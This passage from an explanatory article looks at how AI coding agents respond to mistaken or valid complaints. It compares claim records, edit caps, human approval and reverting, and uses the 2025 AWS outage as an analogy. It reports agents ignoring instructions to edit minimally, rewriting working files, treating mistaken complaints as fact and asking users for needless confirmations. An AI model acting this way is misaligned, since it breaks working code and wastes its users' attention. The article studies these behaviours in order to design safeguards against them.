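Permission to do nothing did not make the agents worse at fixing ordinary bugs. Sonnet solved 72.0% of those tasks without it and 72.5% with it, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 60.8% to 65.5%. But it also made them leave more faulty partial fixes alone, so the permission is riskiest in projects where several agents work on the same bugs.

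Bui tested a more selective method, in which agents recorded what they had verified, with a confidence level for each claim, before reading a complaint. If a vague complaint concerned a claim that the agent considered at least 50% likely to be true, the agent kept the work and asked which case had failed. If the complaint was specific, the agent tested it. The 50% cut-off is the treatment threshold when $H$ and $B$ are equal, but the agent's confidence is only its own estimate.

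In a test on professional reports, agents using the record spoiled 9 of 75 correct drafts after a mistaken complaint, down from 41 without it. They repaired 23 of 25 faulty drafts after a valid complaint, down from 24. These figures suggest the record is worth using unless a missed correction does more than about 11 times as much harm as a spoiled draft, but that ratio is very uncertain because it depends on a difference of one faulty draft.

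The record also helped with finished code. When agents received mistaken complaints about patches they had already tested, they broke 0–9% of working requirements with the record, depending on the model, compared with 9–21% without it. The task success rate rose for three of the four models and fell from 40.7% to 38.6% for the fourth. Earlier in the work, a record can do harm by making a weaker model stick to an unfinished draft. Bui also found that agents sometimes copied a mistaken complaint into a later record as fact, and it then served as evidence for the next decision.

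### When health checks removed healthy servers

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a large outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, showed what can happen when automatic corrections have no limit. It involved fixed rules and no AI agents, but it had every step of a verification cascade. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a fault in the system that manages internet addresses started the outage, and the recovery left a long queue of new servers waiting for their network settings.

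AWS uses load balancers to spread traffic across many servers. A separate system checks the health of these servers and of the load balancers' own machines, and removes any that fail from service. On the morning of 20 October, that system began using new servers before their network settings had fully arrived, so some checks failed on healthy machines. The system removed those machines, put them back when the next check passed, and removed them again when another failed.

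The constant switching overloaded the checking system. Its checks ran late, and the delays triggered a larger correction that moved traffic away from whole groups of data centres. Some customers no longer had enough working capacity for their traffic, and their users got connection errors. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36, engineers switched off the automatic removals, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the connection errors. They turned the removals back on at 2:09 p.m.

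AWS then announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Such a limit helps even if the checks are no more accurate, because a bad check often raises many false alarms together, and the limit keeps most of the servers running while someone finds out what is wrong. The drawback is that in a real disaster, when more servers have failed than the limit allows the system to remove, some failed servers stay in service. In its account, published before the limit had been in use, AWS does not estimate how much harm this could do.

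The outage grew worse because the corrections created more work for the checks. *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) simulates a similar loop among five AI tools that handle tasks such as scheduling, billing and referrals in a doctor's office. The combined harm was about equal to the sum of the separate harms when errors could only pass forward, but 2.2 times as large when referrals fed back into scheduling. The tools made ordinary errors, not false alarms, and the result depends on how the simulation links the tools. It still suggests that designers should look for places where a correction triggers another run of the check that prompted it.

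### Caps and approval for agents

A similar limit for a coding agent might let it change a single file or 50 lines in response to one alarm, after which it would have to stop and report what it had found. The case for this limit rests mostly on the AWS example. Agyekum and Santos found that rewrites were much larger in rounds of correction where a security check got worse than in other rounds. This gives the limit a little indirect support, but large rewrites may simply be more common on difficult problems.

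The scaffold would probably have to enforce the cap on edit size. Bui told agents to keep their edits to a minimum, and they still rewrote files after most mistaken complaints. Wynter's deletion check comes closer to an enforced limit, because it sent the agent back to work whenever a newly added file disappeared. A cap would sometimes block a repair that needed a large change, so the agent would need a way to ask for a higher limit.

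The case for asking a person to approve each irreversible step also rests mainly on analogy with other fields. The person gives an independent second opinion only if they examine the evidence, and someone who gets dozens of requests a day may approve them out of habit. Too many requests are also a form of over-checking. ParanoiaEval treats asking a user to confirm a decision they have already made as an unneeded precaution. Approval therefore makes most sense for a few kinds of action, such as deleting data or sending a message to customers.

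### A version to go back to

Programmers can save a copy of their work before each change and restore it if the change goes wrong. Most coding agents can do this with Git, the standard program for recording versions of code. The difficulty is knowing which version to restore.

Letting coding agents return to saved versions seems to offer only a small gain. Cim and colleagues found that 1–8% of runs that reached a correct patch ended with a broken one, so saved versions could rescue at most that share. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a perfect stopping rule could choose any version that had passed the agent's tests. In SWE-agent, it solved only 1.6 percentage points more tasks than letting the agent finish, or about 6 of 386 runs. An agent could actually follow the rule of returning to the last version that passed, but this gained the same model even less.

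Reverting helped much more in self-correction without tools, where restoring the first answer prevented GPT-OSS-20B's collapse on AIME. It also discarded the occasional good correction that the model had made but not accepted.

Saved versions may also help agents in ways these comparisons miss, for example by making it safer to try a bold repair. Bui tested a method in which agents saved their work in Git, reviewed their changes before submission, and listed and rechecked their main claims. On 30 coding tasks, the full method led to six more successes, while saving and reviewing alone led to five more. With so few tasks, this is only weak evidence, and it does not separate the benefit of saving from that of reviewing.

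### The choices compared

The table lists the measured effects and the drawbacks of each choice. The figures come from different tasks, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the choices.

| Design choice | Who tested it | Benefit | Price in missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| State how much checking or other work is enough | Luo and colleagues | Excess work in 26% of runs instead of 79% | Not measured |
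| Stop after two passing test runs | Yang and colleagues | Cost down by 14–54% | From 2.8 points fewer tasks solved to 0.9 more |
| Require nine verdicts to agree | Samanta and colleagues, without tools | 6.0% of right answers broken instead of 10.9% | 3.5% of wrong answers fixed instead of 6.2% |
| Permit the agent to do nothing | Gloaguen and colleagues | Needless edits in 12–20% of cases instead of 35–40% | Faulty code edited in 6–19% of cases instead of 23–29% |
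| Record claims before reading a complaint | Bui | 12% of correct reports spoiled instead of 55% | 92% of faulty reports repaired instead of 96% |
| Return to the last version that passed | Yang and colleagues | Up to 0.4 points more tasks solved by one model and 2.6 by another | Already included in the benefit |
| Cap the changes that one alarm allows | Analogy with AWS, which announced a cap for servers | Unknown for agents | Large repairs wait or fail |
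| Require a person's approval | Analogy | Unknown for agents | Repairs wait for an answer |

The record of claims seems to protect sound work with fewer drawbacks than allowing the agent to do nothing or requiring verdicts to agree, probably because it gives the agent evidence of which parts of the work it has tested.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The comparison with medicine is weakest where an agent can undo its mistakes. Unlike a surgeon who has removed a healthy ovary, an agent that has deleted a function can restore it in a second and rerun the tests for a few pence. If it works on a copy of the code, it can try a doubtful correction and compare the two versions before choosing one. The harm $H$ is then small, so the threshold for acting is low and it can be reasonable to act on weak alarms.

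However, an agent can restore only what it notices it has broken. Goel and colleagues tried a clean-up script that broke about one patch in nine without failing any of the tests it ran. An unnoticed mistake can reach users, and by then it is harder to undo.

Other actions are permanent from the start. An agent cannot recall an email that a customer has read or recover data that has no copy. Circumstances can also make a normally harmless action hard to reverse. During the AWS outage, failed health checks led one service to shut down some of its own servers while AWS could not reliably start new ones. The service took more than four hours to regain enough capacity.

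If a needless correction does nine times as much harm as a needed one does good, correcting is worthwhile only when the fault is more than 90% likely to be real. Two independent alarms from the terminal agents' average check would raise that probability to only 82%. A third would raise it to about 97%, but all three checks would flag only 23% of real faults. A person who can look at the evidence directly may be a better safeguard than a third automatic check.

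Permanent actions can also justify an extra check at the last moment. In the fault that started the AWS outage, a program checked that its list of server addresses was newer than the one it was about to replace. Unusual delays then held it up while another program installed a more recent list. The first program relied on its old check and overwrote the more recent list with its own. A clean-up program then deleted that list as out of date, which removed every address for a major database service, and engineers had to repair the damage by hand.
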